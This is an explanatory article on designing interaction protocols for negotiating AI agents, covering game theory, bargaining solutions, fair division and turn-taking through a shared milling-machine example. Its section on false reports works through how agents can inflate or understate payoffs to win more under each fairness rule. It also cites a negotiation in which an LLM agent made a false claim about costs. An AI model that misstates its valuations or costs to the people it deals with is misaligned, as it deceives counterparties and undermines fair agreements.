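# Interaction Protocols for AI Agents: Fair Rules for Competition and Cooperation

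## What an interaction protocol is and what its designer can control

An interaction protocol is the set of public rules under which software agents deal with one another. The rules set out which moves each agent may make and in what order, what it can see, and what binds it afterwards. Computer scientists have worked on such rules for more than three decades, drawing mostly on theory from economics. The work has become more useful in practice now that companies let agents built on large language models (LLMs) book, buy and negotiate. Each agent acts for a principal, the person or organisation whose interests it is supposed to further, and different principals often want different things.

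Suppose a furniture maker and a sign maker rent time on the same milling machine, and each leaves its bookings to an agent. Both need Thursday morning. The workshop that owns the machine could give the slot to whichever agent asks first, let the agents take turns choosing slots, sell the slot to the higher bidder, or keep the machine off until the agents agree on a deal. If the first to ask gets the slot, an agent gains by booking early and booking more time than its company needs. If the slot is sold, an agent gains by guessing well what the other company would pay. If the agents must bargain, the company with the less urgent order can hold out longer. The orders and deadlines are the same in every case, but a sensible agent would behave differently under each rule. Wellman, Walsh and colleagues (2001), in *Auction Protocols for Decentralized Scheduling*, call this kind of problem decentralised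 scheduling, which means allocating a resource to competing uses over time.

### Message format, protocol and strategy

*Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1996) uses "protocol" to mean the rules by which agents come to agreements, including the deals open to them and the permitted sequence of offers and counter-offers. Network engineers use the same word for the structure of the messages that computers exchange. To avoid confusion, that structure is better called a "message format".

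A message format for the milling machine might have fields for the sender, the slot and a price. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) describes three layers in a messaging standard: a working connection, a common structure, and a shared understanding of what the words mean. All three can work while nobody knows whose turn it is, or whether an offer sent on Tuesday still stands on Wednesday. The protocol has to specify these things. *Automated Negotiation* (Jennings, Faratin and colleagues, 2001) lists what a protocol must cover: who may take part, what stages the encounter can be in (bids open, bids closed), which events move it from one stage to the next, and which messages each participant may send to whom at each stage. The industry standards A2A and MCP do not go this far. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) points out that they cover how agents find and reach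 tools and one another, but do not guarantee that a negotiation will be efficient, fair or hard to manipulate.

A strategy is an agent's private plan for choosing moves within the protocol. Zlotkin and Rosenschein compare the protocol to the rules for moving chess pieces, and the strategy to the way a player decides on the next move. The workshop writes the rules but not the strategies.

Even when a designer can prove that one strategy is best, a particular agent may not follow it. Albayaydh and Zhao ran sealed-bid auctions that were strategy-proof, meaning that no bidder can gain by misstating what the item is worth to it. Agents using one language model bid their exact valuation in all 30 trials. Agents using another did so in only 3.3% of trials, although their bids were close and the item still went to the right bidder every time. The sample was small, with two models and 30 trials each.

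### Order, information and commitment

A designer who cannot alter what the agents are after can still alter the situation in which they pursue it. One lever is the order of moves. If the sign maker's agent may propose a timetable and the furniture maker's agent may only accept or refuse, a purely self-interested proposer will ask for nearly everything, since a single hour on the machine beats none. Allow a counter-offer and that advantage shrinks. (People often refuse very small offers in experiments of this kind. In studies that Albayaydh and Zhao review, so do language models, unless someone instructs them to maximise their own gain.)

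The designer can also control what agents can see and what they have to show. Zlotkin and Rosenschein's *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* gives the example of two cars approaching an intersection. Each can tell from the other's lane where it is heading, but not how much the other values getting through. If priority goes to whoever declares the greater urgency, both have a reason to exaggerate. Where agents divide up work according to the tasks they report, an agent can also hide a task or invent one. In the workshop, the designer could respond by publishing the machine's usage log, asking for the customer order behind an urgent booking, or keeping bids sealed so that neither agent can trim its own bid to just above the other's.

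A protocol also has to settle what is binding. In Zlotkin and Rosenschein's model, agents first negotiate a joint plan and then carry out all of it, and an outside party can enforce the deal. Without that enforcement, a Thursday booking is only a statement of intent. LLM agents usually talk in ordinary language, which is prone to ambiguity, as Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) warn in *Contemporary Agent Technology*. "Thursday should work for us" might be an acceptance or a pleasantry. A protocol for such agents therefore has to specify which message counts as a commitment, for instance by reserving a separate "accept" message for it and treating everything else as non-binding.

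### Shared and conflicting interests

How much a designer can achieve with these controls depends on how far the agents' interests conflict. Game theory is the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. It describes an encounter as a game with three elements: the players, the strategies open to them, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) adds a fourth, the information each player holds.

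In a common-interest game, everyone gains or loses together. For example, two agents that schedule different jobs for the same furniture maker only have to coordinate. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. If both companies want as many of the machine's 40 weekly hours as possible, and all hours are equally useful, then every extra hour for one is an hour less for the other, and they can only negotiate how many hours each gets.

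Most encounters lie somewhere between. The sign maker may prefer mornings and the furniture maker long unbroken runs, so that some timetables suit both companies better than others, while each would still like more hours than it gets. Such games, in which interests partly coincide and partly conflict, are mixed-motive games. Hao and colleagues write an agent's payoff in them as

payoff = α × (its private payoff) + (1 − α) × (a payoff the whole group shares),

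with α between 0 and 1. When α is 0 for every agent, the game is one of common interest. The designer of a protocol does not get to set α, which depends on the principal and on whoever built the agent. Mixed motives are also becoming the usual case. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, the spread of agents is moving AI away from mostly cooperative exchanges between one model and one user, and towards encounters among many parties with mixed motives.

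### The prisoner's dilemma

The mixed-motive games that give designers the most trouble are social dilemmas, in which each agent gains by not cooperating, though all would be better off if all cooperated. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, which could arise in the workshop when each agent decides at the end of a shift whether to pay for cleaning and recalibrating the machine. Cleaning costs the company that pays for it 1 unit and saves the other company 2. Each company starts from a payoff of 1, the agents choose at the same time, and they will not meet again. The furniture maker's payoff comes first in each cell.

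| | Sign maker cleans | Sign maker does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Furniture maker cleans** | (2, 2) | (0, 3) |
| **Furniture maker does not** | (3, 0) | (1, 1) |

If the sign maker cleans, the furniture maker gets 3 by not cleaning and 2 by cleaning. If the sign maker does not clean, the furniture maker gets 1 by not cleaning and 0 by cleaning. Not cleaning therefore strictly dominates cleaning, which means that it gives the furniture maker a higher payoff whatever the sign maker does. The sign maker's payoffs have the same pattern, so two self-interested agents leave the machine dirty and get 1 each.

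That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. A company that started cleaning alone would fall from 1 to 0. Mutual cleaning is not an equilibrium, because either company could move from 2 to 3 by stopping. Dominance is a stronger condition than equilibrium, because a player with a dominant strategy can choose it without predicting what the other will do. Many games have equilibria but no dominant strategies. If the companies only need to avoid picking the same slot, "furniture in the morning, signs in the afternoon" is an equilibrium, and so is the reverse. The agents cannot work out which one to expect by calculation alone, but they can if they share a simple rule such as alphabetical order.

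An outcome is Pareto efficient when nobody can gain without making someone else worse off. The equilibrium at (1, 1) is not efficient, since both companies would prefer (2, 2). The other three outcomes are efficient, including (3, 0) and (0, 3), where one company does all the cleaning and the other takes all the benefit, so an efficient outcome can be very unequal.

Current LLM agents mostly play the game as the theory predicts. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) used these same payoffs and found that recent models consistently defect when they play only once. The Cooperative AI Foundation cautions against reading too much into such experiments, since the classic games probably appear in the models' training data and small changes in framing can shift the results.

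In a single encounter, the designer cannot change the outcome by changing the order of moves, but can change it by allowing binding commitments. If the sign maker chooses second, after seeing what the furniture maker did, it still does better by not cleaning. It gets 3 instead of 2 if the furniture maker cleaned, and 1 instead of 0 if it did not. The furniture maker can foresee this, so it does not clean either. Now suppose the furniture maker's agent can give the workshop an irrevocable instruction, which the sign maker's agent can read, to clean if the sign maker cleans and not otherwise. The sign maker then gets 2 if it cleans and 1 if it does not, so it cleans. The furniture maker also gets 2 instead of 1, so it has good reason to give the instruction.

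### Five criteria for a good protocol

A designer needs criteria for choosing between protocols, and Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin proposed five in their book *Rules of Encounter* (1994): efficiency, stability, simplicity, distribution and symmetry. Their 1996 articles define the same five. They had in mind a standards meeting where representatives of several companies compare the proven properties of candidate protocols and pick one to build into their agents.

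Efficiency rules out wasteful outcomes, such as a timetable that gives mornings to the company that wanted afternoons and afternoons to the one that wanted mornings. Zlotkin and Rosenschein use Pareto efficiency as their main test and the sum of everyone's benefits as a secondary one, because no self-interested agent would accept less for itself just to raise the total.

Stability means that once the companies have agreed on a strategy for their agents, none of them has a reason to program a different one. It excludes any protocol under which a company benefits from programming its agent to exaggerate. A protocol that meets this requirement for one kind of work may fail it for another, similar kind. Zlotkin and Rosenschein studied agents that redistribute tasks among themselves, including deals in which a weighted lottery decides which agent does everything. They proved that under such deals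 an agent never benefits from lying about its tasks if costs are "concave", which means that extra jobs never add more cost to a longer list than to a shorter list contained in it. Database queries have this property, but delivery rounds do not, since one more address can be a short detour on one route and a long one on another. In the wider class of "subadditive" problems, where combining two lists never costs more than doing them separately, they found that an agent often does benefit from inventing a decoy task.

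A simple protocol requires little computation and messaging, and rewarding agents for trying to outguess each other makes a protocol less simple. Stable protocols are easier to make simple, because the best strategy is public and an agent only has to carry it out. A distributed protocol does not depend on a central decision maker, whose failure would stop everything. Distribution is probably the criterion that designers give up most readily. The workshop's booking server violates it, and so does any auctioneer, but the Contract Net, an early scheme in which any agent can announce tasks and invite bids, comes close to meeting it.

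Symmetry is the fairness condition. No company wants a process with an arbitrary bias against its agent, so Zlotkin and Rosenschein require a protocol to ignore irrelevant features, such as which manufacturer built the agent. The alphabetical rule for morning slots fails this test. A protocol may still treat agents differently for a relevant reason, such as one agent having many more tasks to carry out. In their other article of that year, Zlotkin and Rosenschein describe symmetry as a preference that agents should not play different roles, and justify it mainly by convenience, since nobody then has to decide who plays which. The first version is the one that matters for fairness, and it demands little. A coin toss between (3, 0) and (0, 3) in the cleaning game satisfies it, even though one company ends up with nothing. How evenly the benefits should fall is a separate choice. At the imagined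 standards meeting, one proposed protocol narrows the gap between the agents' benefits, but everyone does a little worse, and the representatives have to decide whether they want that.

The criteria can also conflict. Zlotkin and Rosenschein compared a strict mechanism with a tolerant one for agents that know each other's goals but not how much those goals are worth, and found the strict one more stable and the tolerant one more efficient. Their theory also rests on simplifying assumptions, some of which fit today's agents badly. *Protocols for Negotiation in literature*, a summary of the book, lists several: agents ignore future negotiations, all agents have the same abilities at the same cost, and no money changes hands.

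### Why rules matter when agents have different owners

Much of this would be unnecessary if one organisation built all the agents. Zlotkin and Rosenschein distinguish two research traditions on this point. In distributed problem solving, a single designer can impose a good way to behave on every agent. In multi-agent systems nobody has that power, and a designer can at most arrange the environment so that self-interested agents benefit from behaving that way. Nisan and Ronen (2001), in *Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, made the same argument about the internet. Designers had always assumed that computers would follow instructions, apart from a few faulty or malicious ones. Once the computers belong to different people, it is more reasonable to expect each of them to manipulate the protocol for its owner's benefit, and to design for that from the start.

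The workshop can refuse late bids, hide one company's order book from the other, and keep the deposit of a company that fails to turn up. It cannot dictate the companies' strategies, and Zlotkin and Rosenschein doubt that trying to would work. They suggest publishing a strategy instead, proving that no company can do better with another, and letting the companies adopt it out of self-interest. Following the protocol must also be in each participant's interest, a property Jennings and colleagues call individual rationality, because a furniture maker that does better renting a machine across town will leave.

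An alternative is to make the agents kinder. A principal can tell its agent to adopt a prosocial persona, or a developer can train its model towards moral choices. Tewolde and colleagues object that both methods rely on well-meaning users or developers to apply them. This seems right for a workshop that anyone can join, but less so where a single developer's model runs the agents on both sides, since the training then reaches all of them at once. In the payoff table, if the furniture maker's agent always cleans and the sign maker's agent never does, the furniture maker gets 0 and the sign maker gets 3. Sooner or later, someone at the furniture maker will delete the instruction. People face the same temptation, but norms, laws and institutions hold it in check. The Cooperative AI Foundation notes that the corresponding safeguards for AI agents are mostly not in place.

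## Fairness principles that can be written into rules

Symmetry, the fairness condition in *Rules of Encounter*, does not specify how much each principal should gain. Economists have several precise answers, all of which describe the problem using a set of possible agreements and a disagreement point. Each possible agreement has a payoff for every agent, and the disagreement point is what each agent gets if they reach no agreement. An agent's gain is its payoff minus its disagreement payoff.

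Suppose the workshop has 100 machine hours to divide this month. Agent A, acting for the furniture maker, gains 1 from every hour. Agent B, acting for the sign maker, gains 4 from every hour but can use at most 60. Without an agreement the machine stays off, so the disagreement point is zero for both. If B gets h hours, the gains are

A's gain = 100 − h, and B's gain = 4h, with h no greater than 60.

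### Four ways to divide a gain

The utilitarian rule maximises the sum of the gains. Here the sum is 100 + 3h, which rises with every hour that goes to B, so B gets all 60 hours it can use.

The Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950, maximises the product of the agents' gains. If one agent gains 100 − h and the other gains 4h, the product is largest when h is 50. Since a product is zero whenever one factor is zero, this rule never leaves an agent with no gain if some agreement would benefit both.

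The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, from 1975, looks at the most each agent could hope for. It gives both agents the same fraction of that maximum, and makes the fraction as large as possible. A could gain at most 100, by taking every hour, and B at most 240, from 60 hours. Setting (100 − h)/100 equal to 4h/240 gives h = 37.5, at which point each agent has 62.5% of its maximum. (With three or more agents, insisting on equal fractions can be wasteful. A common extension raises the lowest fraction as far as possible, then the second lowest, and so on.)

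The egalitarian rule, also called maximin, maximises the smaller of the two gains. In this example, the smaller gain is largest when both gains are equal. Setting 100 − h = 4h gives B 20 hours.

| Rule | What it maximises | B's hours | A's gain | B's gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Sum of gains | 60 | 40 | 240 | 280 |
| Nash | Product of gains | 50 | 50 | 200 | 250 |
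| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Equal fraction of each agent's maximum | 37.5 | 62.5 | 150 | 212.5 |
| Egalitarian | Smaller gain | 20 | 80 | 80 | 160 |

All four outcomes are Pareto efficient, so efficiency is no basis for choosing between them. Three of the rules depend on the disagreement point. If A could gain 20 by renting a machine across town, B's hours would fall to 40 under the Nash solution, about 34 under Kalai-Smorodinsky and 16 under the egalitarian rule, but stay at 60 under the utilitarian rule.

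The Nash solution splits the hours equally here because each agent's gain is proportional to its hours and B's limit does not affect the result. In general, an equal split of the resource is a poor guide to the outcome under any of the four rules. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) reports that language-model agents requested equal amounts of a shared resource in 12.5% of rounds, and that 48.8% of those rounds ended suboptimally. The agents' projects had different needs, which an unequal split could have served better.

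### Reasons for preferring each rule

The utilitarian rule counts every unit of benefit equally, whoever receives it. It comes from classical utilitarianism, and its main attraction is efficiency. The usual objection is that it can neglect anyone who gains less from the same resources. Cao, Ding and Granot (2023), in *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness*, give the example of donor kidneys in the United States, where 43,617 new patients joined the waiting list in 2021 and surgeons performed 25,490 transplants. A policy that only maximised the years of healthy life gained would disadvantage groups of patients who can expect fewer healthy years from a transplant.

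The case for the Nash solution rests on axioms, which are conditions that a fair rule should arguably meet. Nash proved that only his rule meets these four:

- The outcome is Pareto efficient.
- The rule treats the players alike if the problem does.
- Changing the units in which a player measures its payoff makes no difference.
- Removing agreements that the rule would not have chosen anyway makes no difference.

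Cao and colleagues state formally that no move away from the Nash solution produces percentage gains that outweigh the percentage losses. For example, moving to the utilitarian outcome raises B's gain by 20% and cuts A's by 20%. The underlying philosophical view is roughly that fairness is what equals would agree to for their mutual advantage, each starting from what it could get alone.

Kalai and Smorodinsky objected to the fourth axiom. Suppose B buys equipment that lets it use 100 hours instead of 60. The Nash solution gives B 50 hours in both cases, and would do so even if B could use only 50. Kalai and Smorodinsky thought that an agent whose possibilities improve should do at least as well as before, and under their rule B's share rises from 37.5 hours to 50. David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) defends a similar idea in moral philosophy. It argues that rational bargainers should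 minimize the largest relative concession any of them makes, which for two parties gives the same answer as the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule.

The egalitarian rule gives priority to whoever is worse off, an idea associated with the philosopher John Rawls. The rule can demand a lot from the better-off party. Compared with the utilitarian outcome, B gives up 160 so that A gains 40.

One way to choose among the rules is to imagine that the companies must agree on one before learning which of them will be A and which B. Philosophers call this a choice behind a veil of ignorance. The economist John Harsanyi argued that a rational chooser with an equal chance of either position would maximise its expected gain. That favours the utilitarian rule, which offers 140 on average, against 125, 106.25 and 80 for the others. Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), held that people behind the veil have no basis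 for assigning such chances and would first make the worst position as good as possible. That favours the egalitarian rule, under which the worse-off party gets 80 instead of 62.5, 50 or 40. The veil therefore supports impartiality, but which rule it favours depends on how one should treat the uncertainty.

Harsanyi's reasoning seems to fit machine bookings better, because a company books many times, sometimes with the more urgent order and sometimes not, and can survive a bad month. The case for protecting the worst position is stronger when an agent bargains over something its principal cannot do without, such as housing. Rawls intended the maximin rule for the basic institutions of a society, not for small-scale decisions.

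### The cost of fairness

The total gain in the example falls from 280 to 250, 212.5 and 160 as the rule changes. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, introduced a measure of this loss:

price of fairness = (largest possible total − total under the fair rule) / largest possible total.

The Nash solution therefore costs 10.7% here, Kalai-Smorodinsky 24.1% and the egalitarian rule 42.9%.

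For two players with the same maximum gain, Cao and colleagues proved that the Nash solution loses at most 6.7% of the highest possible total gain, improving on an earlier bound of 8.6%. The loss in the machine-hours example is larger because the agents' maximum gains are 100 and 240. If both agents' gains are rescaled to a maximum of 1, the same allocation loses only 4.8%. The possible loss grows as the maximum gains become more unequal, and it is largest when one player could gain a great deal and all the others very little. In that case, the worst-case loss approaches 100% as the number of players grows. These are upper limits, and the loss in a typical problem may be much smaller.

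If the gains are in money and the agents can pay each other, fairness need not reduce the total gain. B takes 60 hours, the total is 280, and B pays A 100, so each ends up with 140. The Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules all give this outcome when payments are possible. A designer who worries that fairness will reduce the total should therefore first check whether the protocol could allow payments.

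Equality alone is too weak a requirement. *Decentralized Trading Networks* (2026) points out that making no trades always satisfies it, since everyone gets zero. Fairness can also conflict with stability. The same paper considers "core" outcomes, in which no group of traders could do better by dealing only among themselves. In every such outcome, a trader that the market can do without gets nothing.

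### Comparing gains between agents

The utilitarian and egalitarian rules both compare A's gain with B's, so they need a common scale. Suppose B's agent reports its gains in units of ten, so that an hour is worth 0.4 instead of 4, and nobody notices. The utilitarian rule now gives B no hours, because A appears to benefit more from each one. The egalitarian rule gives B all 60 hours, because B appears to be badly off. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules still give B 50 and 37.5 hours, respectively.

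Sometimes a common scale exists. Cao and colleagues mention years of healthy life for transplant patients, minutes of delay for airlines, and money for most businesses. But if two language-model agents each rate timetables from 0 to 10 for their own companies, there is no reason to think a 7 from one means the same as a 7 from the other. The Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky rule is safer for scores like these, which only express one principal's preferences.

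### Indivisible items

Hours are easy to divide, but many things, such as a delivery job or the only Thursday slot, are not. With one valuable item and two agents, any allocation leaves at least one of them with nothing.

The two classic standards for dividing indivisible items fairly are proportionality and envy-freeness. An allocation among n agents is proportional if each agent values its own bundle at at least 1/n of what it thinks the whole set is worth. It is envy-free if no agent values another's bundle above its own. When the value of a bundle is the sum of its items' values, every envy-free allocation is also proportional, but a proportional allocation may not be envy-free. Each agent judges bundles by its own values, so neither standard requires comparing one agent's gains with another's.

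*Fair Division of Indivisible Goods* (Amanatidis, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which neither standard can be met. Three agents value five items as follows.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1** | 15 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| **Agent 2** | 7 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| **Agent 3** | 20 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Agent 3 reaches a third of its total value only if it receives item 1 or all four other items. If it receives the other four, only item 1 is left for agents 1 and 2, so one of them gets nothing. If it receives item 1, agent 1 needs at least three of the four remaining items and agent 2 needs at least two, so there aren't enough for both.

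Researchers have therefore weakened both standards. An allocation is envy-free up to one item (EF1) if no agent would prefer another's bundle after some single item was removed from it. Giving items 3 and 4 to agent 1, items 2 and 5 to agent 2, and item 1 to agent 3 meets this condition. Agent 1 values its own bundle at 4 and agent 2's at 9, but would value agent 2's at only 3 without item 5. EF1 allocations always exist, and agents can reach one by taking turns picking items. However, the removed item may account for most of the bundle's value. If one heir gets a house and a lamp and the other gets only a better lamp, the allocation is still EF1, because the second heir would not envy the first once the house was removed.

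The maximin share weakens proportionality instead. An agent's maximin share is the highest value it can guarantee itself by dividing all the items into n bundles and receiving the one it values least. Agent 1's maximin share is 6, from the bundles {1}, {2, 3, 4} and {5}, so the allocation above gives it too little. Swapping items 3 and 5 between agents 1 and 2 fixes this. Agent 1 then has 8, and agent 2 has 10, which is above its maximin share of 7.

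Unlike EF1, a full maximin share for everyone is sometimes impossible, even with three agents. The best general guarantee is now 7/9 of the share, according to *The Golden Ratio* (Hosseini and Pathak, 2026). EF1 alone guarantees a weaker form of the share, in which each of n agents gets at least what it could secure by sorting the items into 2n − 1 bundles and taking the worst. Hosseini and Pathak proved that some EF1 allocation always does better, lowering the number of bundles to about 1.618n. For ten agents, that means 16 bundles instead of 19, and with fewer bundles, the worst one is worth more.

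Amanatidis and colleagues explain that an allocation that maximises Nash's product, the product of the agents' values, is always both EF1 and Pareto efficient. This is a good reason to maximise this product by default where a central server can do the computation.

### Fair procedures

The principles so far concern outcomes, while procedural fairness concerns how agents reach them. At a minimum, it requires that the same rules apply to every agent, whatever its name, so that if two agents swapped places, they would also swap outcomes. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, call this impartiality and regard it as one of the few uncontroversial requirements. All four bargaining rules satisfy it, but so do many rules that few people would call fair, such as a two-second reply limit when one company can afford a much faster agent.

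Caiata, Blair and Larson (2026) propose a more demanding principle, equal voice, in *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits*. In their example, two children both rank the front car seat first, the back right second and the back left third. If one child always sits in the back right while the other alternates between the best and worst seats, their average satisfaction may be equal, but only one of them ever sits in front. In the formal version, a group of N agents repeatedly chooses one option that affects them all. Each agent controls 1/N of the probability and may place it only on its own favourite option. If two agents prefer option A and one prefers option B, the group should choose A two-thirds of the time. This guarantees every agent at least 1/N of the highest expected payoff it could have had.

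The drawback is that equal voice rules out compromise. Suppose one timetable is worth 1 to the furniture maker and 0 to the sign maker, another is worth the reverse, and a third is worth 0.9 to each. Equal voice means tossing a coin between the first two, for an expected value of 0.5 each, and never using the third. Caiata and colleagues accept such losses as a consequence of treating representation as a goal in itself, and the losses were small in their experiments. They appeal to Rawls's idea that a fair procedure can make its result fair, and to T. M. Scanlon's view that a decision is legitimate if nobody subject to it could reasonably reject it. They also cite evidence that people care about being heard, such as a woman who left court angry after a judge dismissed her traffic ticket without listening to her argument. That is a good reason to give people a say in rules that govern their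 lives, but a weaker reason to impose a coin toss on two companies that both prefer the third timetable.

Totals can also hide differences in timing. *Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents may receive equal hours even if one of them has long and unpredictable waits.

### How agents treat and inform each other

Psychologists who study organisations also distinguish interactional fairness, which consists of interpersonal fairness (respectful treatment) and informational fairness (honest and adequate explanations). Language-model agents negotiate in ordinary language, so both can affect whether they reach a deal.

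Binkyte (2025), in *Interactional Fairness in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, tested this with two GPT-4 agents dividing ten tokens. The first agent proposed a split of 5:5, 6:4 or 7:3, in a respectful or dismissive tone, and with a clear or vague justification. The second agent rated the message and accepted or rejected the offer. Half the negotiations were framed as collaborative and half as competitive. Binkyte ran each of the 24 combinations five times.

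The proposed split mattered most, and the second agent nearly always rejected 7:3. In the collaborative setting it mostly accepted 5:5 whatever the tone, but accepted 6:4 only when the offer came with both respect and a clear explanation. Tone had more influence in the collaborative setting, and explanation in the competitive one. Some agents turned down an equal split because the proposer was rude, against the interests of the principal they were supposed to serve.

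The instructions probably account for part of this. Binkyte told the second agent to assess tone and justification, and in the competitive version added that the first agent's pursuit of its own gain had to be properly justified. The experiment shows that GPT-4 could apply such standards when prompted, but not how far agents do so unprompted. Making interactional fairness a condition of agreement is also risky, because language models can easily produce polite text, and an agent that has learned to sound considerate could use this to obtain 6:4 splits. A protocol can reduce this risk by requiring reasons that the other side can check, such as an order number and a deadline, and by keeping tone out of the decision.

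### Agents with different ideas of fairness

If a designer leaves the choice of principle to the agents, agents built on different principles may never coordinate, even though each principle gives a reasonable answer. Stastny and colleagues show this with a small game in which two players get nothing unless they choose the same option. If both choose the first option, one gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose the second, they get 2 each. Under the utilitarian rule they should choose the first option, and under the egalitarian rule the second. Under the Nash rule they should decide between the two with a coin toss that both can see, which gives them 3 and 1.5 on average.

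Stastny and colleagues found that learning algorithms designed to produce cooperation fail in this way when developers train the agents separately. Agents that could switch between fairness principles cooperated significantly more often. However, an agent that readily adopts the other side's idea of fairness is easier to exploit.

The disagreement can occur even when everyone knows all the payoffs. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes a case where one side considers the Nash solution fair and the other prefers Kalai-Smorodinsky. In the machine-hours example, B would insist on 50 hours and A on 62.5. Together they would demand 112.5 hours when only 100 are available, so the machine would stay off.

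A designer also can't count on whatever sense of fairness a model has picked up. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) reviews evidence that pretraining can lead language models to bargain fairly but doesn't guarantee it, and that further training for reward can destroy this fairness. It concludes that the system should enforce fairness while the agents negotiate, whatever their training. The evidence is more mixed than that conclusion suggests, since the review also mentions a training curriculum that restored nearly equal outcomes. But the workshop doesn't control how the companies' agents are trained. It can state in its rules that it divides hours by the Nash solution, so that A and B don't have to argue about which division rule to use.

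### False reports

A rule can only use the payoffs that agents report, and each of the four bargaining rules rewards some kind of lie. Under the utilitarian rule, A can get all 100 hours instead of 40 by exaggerating its gain to 5 per hour. B can benefit under the egalitarian rule by understating its gain. If it claims to gain only 1 per hour, it gets 50 hours instead of 20, and its true gain rises from 80 to 200.

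Under the other two rules, an agent gains nothing by inflating all its figures by the same factor, but it can gain from other lies. If A falsely claims to have an outside alternative worth 40, the Nash solution gives it 70 hours instead of 50. If B falsely claims it could use all 100 hours, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives it 50 instead of 37.5.

Rules for indivisible items have the same problem. Suppose one agent values two items at 6 and 4, another values them at 9 and 1, and the protocol maximises the product of the reported values. If both report honestly, the first agent gets the item it values at 4, because 4 × 9 is more than 6 × 1. If it instead claims to value the items at 10 and 0, it gets the item it values at 6.

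*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) cites a theorem about trade between a buyer and a seller, which Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983. When each side's valuation is private and neither can be sure in advance that a trade is worthwhile, no protocol can have all of these properties: honesty is each side's best policy, both take part willingly, no outsider adds money, and every worthwhile trade takes place. Designers often give up the last property.

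In an example from *Who Should Know What?* (2026), a GPT-5.1 buyer and a Claude Sonnet 5 seller negotiated while knowing little about each other's position. The negotiation involved a false claim about costs and ended without a trade, although trading at the final price of 26 would have left the seller 3.6 and the buyer 0.6 better off.

Publishing more information makes lying harder, but it can also show an agent how much it could take. *Who Should Know What?* reports 30 negotiations between two copies of the same model under full information, in which agents made 17 final offers, 13 of them raising the agent's demand. In 30 negotiations with coarser information, agents made 5 final offers, 2 of them raising the demand. These counts are small, but they suggest that protocol designers should disclose the facts their fairness rule needs and be cautious about disclosing anything else.

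### When two agents apply the same rule and cannot trade

Honest agents that share a principle can still fail to agree, because they may estimate values differently. Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, models a seller and a buyer who each give their agent a fixed instruction about fair prices. The seller's agent must leave the buyer a share η of the item's value and therefore charges (1 − η) times its estimate. The buyer's agent must secure a share σ of the value and therefore pays at most (1 − σ) times its own estimate. They can trade only if

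(1 − η) × seller's estimate ≤ (1 − σ) × buyer's estimate.

Suppose both principals choose 20%. Their rules are equal in that both reserve the same share for the buyer, although the split is far from even. If the seller's agent estimates the value at 100, it asks for 80. If the buyer's agent estimates it at 90, it will pay no more than 72. The agents don't trade, even though both are honest. If both had used the estimate of 90, the seller's agent would have asked for 72 and the buyer's agent would have paid it.

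With equal shares, trade fails whenever the seller's estimate is higher than the buyer's. Proof that the seller's agent followed its rule does not help, because the agents disagree about the value, not the rule. Xie distinguishes this case from a conflict of policy, in which the buyer demands a larger share than the seller will leave. Evidence about what the seller's agent knows can sometimes bring the estimates together, but no evidence can resolve a conflict of policy.

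Proof of compliance can also let buyers relax their instructions, which they tend to make stricter when they cannot tell whether a seller's agent is keeping its promise. In one of Xie's numerical examples, verification leads the seller to choose restrained prices and the buyer to lower its required share from 25% to 5%. The seller's payoff rises from 0.85 to 1.10, before the cost of verification. These figures depend on the model's chosen parameters, and a real market would probably produce different ones.

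A fairness rule needs an agreed source for its numbers. If the workshop divides hours by the Nash solution, it should also specify how to determine what an hour is worth to each company, for instance from past invoices, and what happens if the companies dispute the figure.

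## Taking turns

Companies can take turns even if they cannot agree on what an hour is worth. They need only a rule for deciding whose turn it is, and don't have to value the hours or pay each other.

### The Battle of the Exes

A two-player game called the Battle of the Exes shows the basic problem. *Modeling the formation of social conventions from embodied real-time interactions* gives the story behind it. A couple has just broken up, both take their coffee break at the same time, and the neighbourhood has one great coffee shop and one average one. If both go to the same shop, neither enjoys the break. In the version in *The Coordination Gap* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026), the great coffee is worth 3, the average coffee 2, and meeting each other 0.

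Suppose the exes choose at the same moment and cannot talk. If neither has a claim to the better shop, the natural equilibrium is for each to choose at random, with odds that leave the other indifferent between the shops. If one goes to the great shop with probability p, the other can expect

3 × (1 − p) at the great shop, or 2 × p at the average one.

These are equal when p is 0.6, and each ex then gets 1.2 a day on average. They run into each other on 52% of days. If they alternate instead, each gets 3 one day and 2 the next, an average of 2.5.

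Alternation also needs no punishment to keep it going. In the cleaning game, either company could gain by stopping, so cooperation depends on a contract or some other threat. When the exes alternate, the one due the average coffee would get 0 instead of 2 by going to the great shop, and the other would get 0 instead of 3 by leaving it. Each day's arrangement is a Nash equilibrium by itself, and so is any fixed schedule of such days.

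Unfair schedules can be stable too. If one ex goes to the great shop every day, the other can do no better than average coffee. The total payoff is 5 a day, the same as with alternation, so neither stability nor efficiency favours the fair schedule. The players need a convention or a published rule to reach it.

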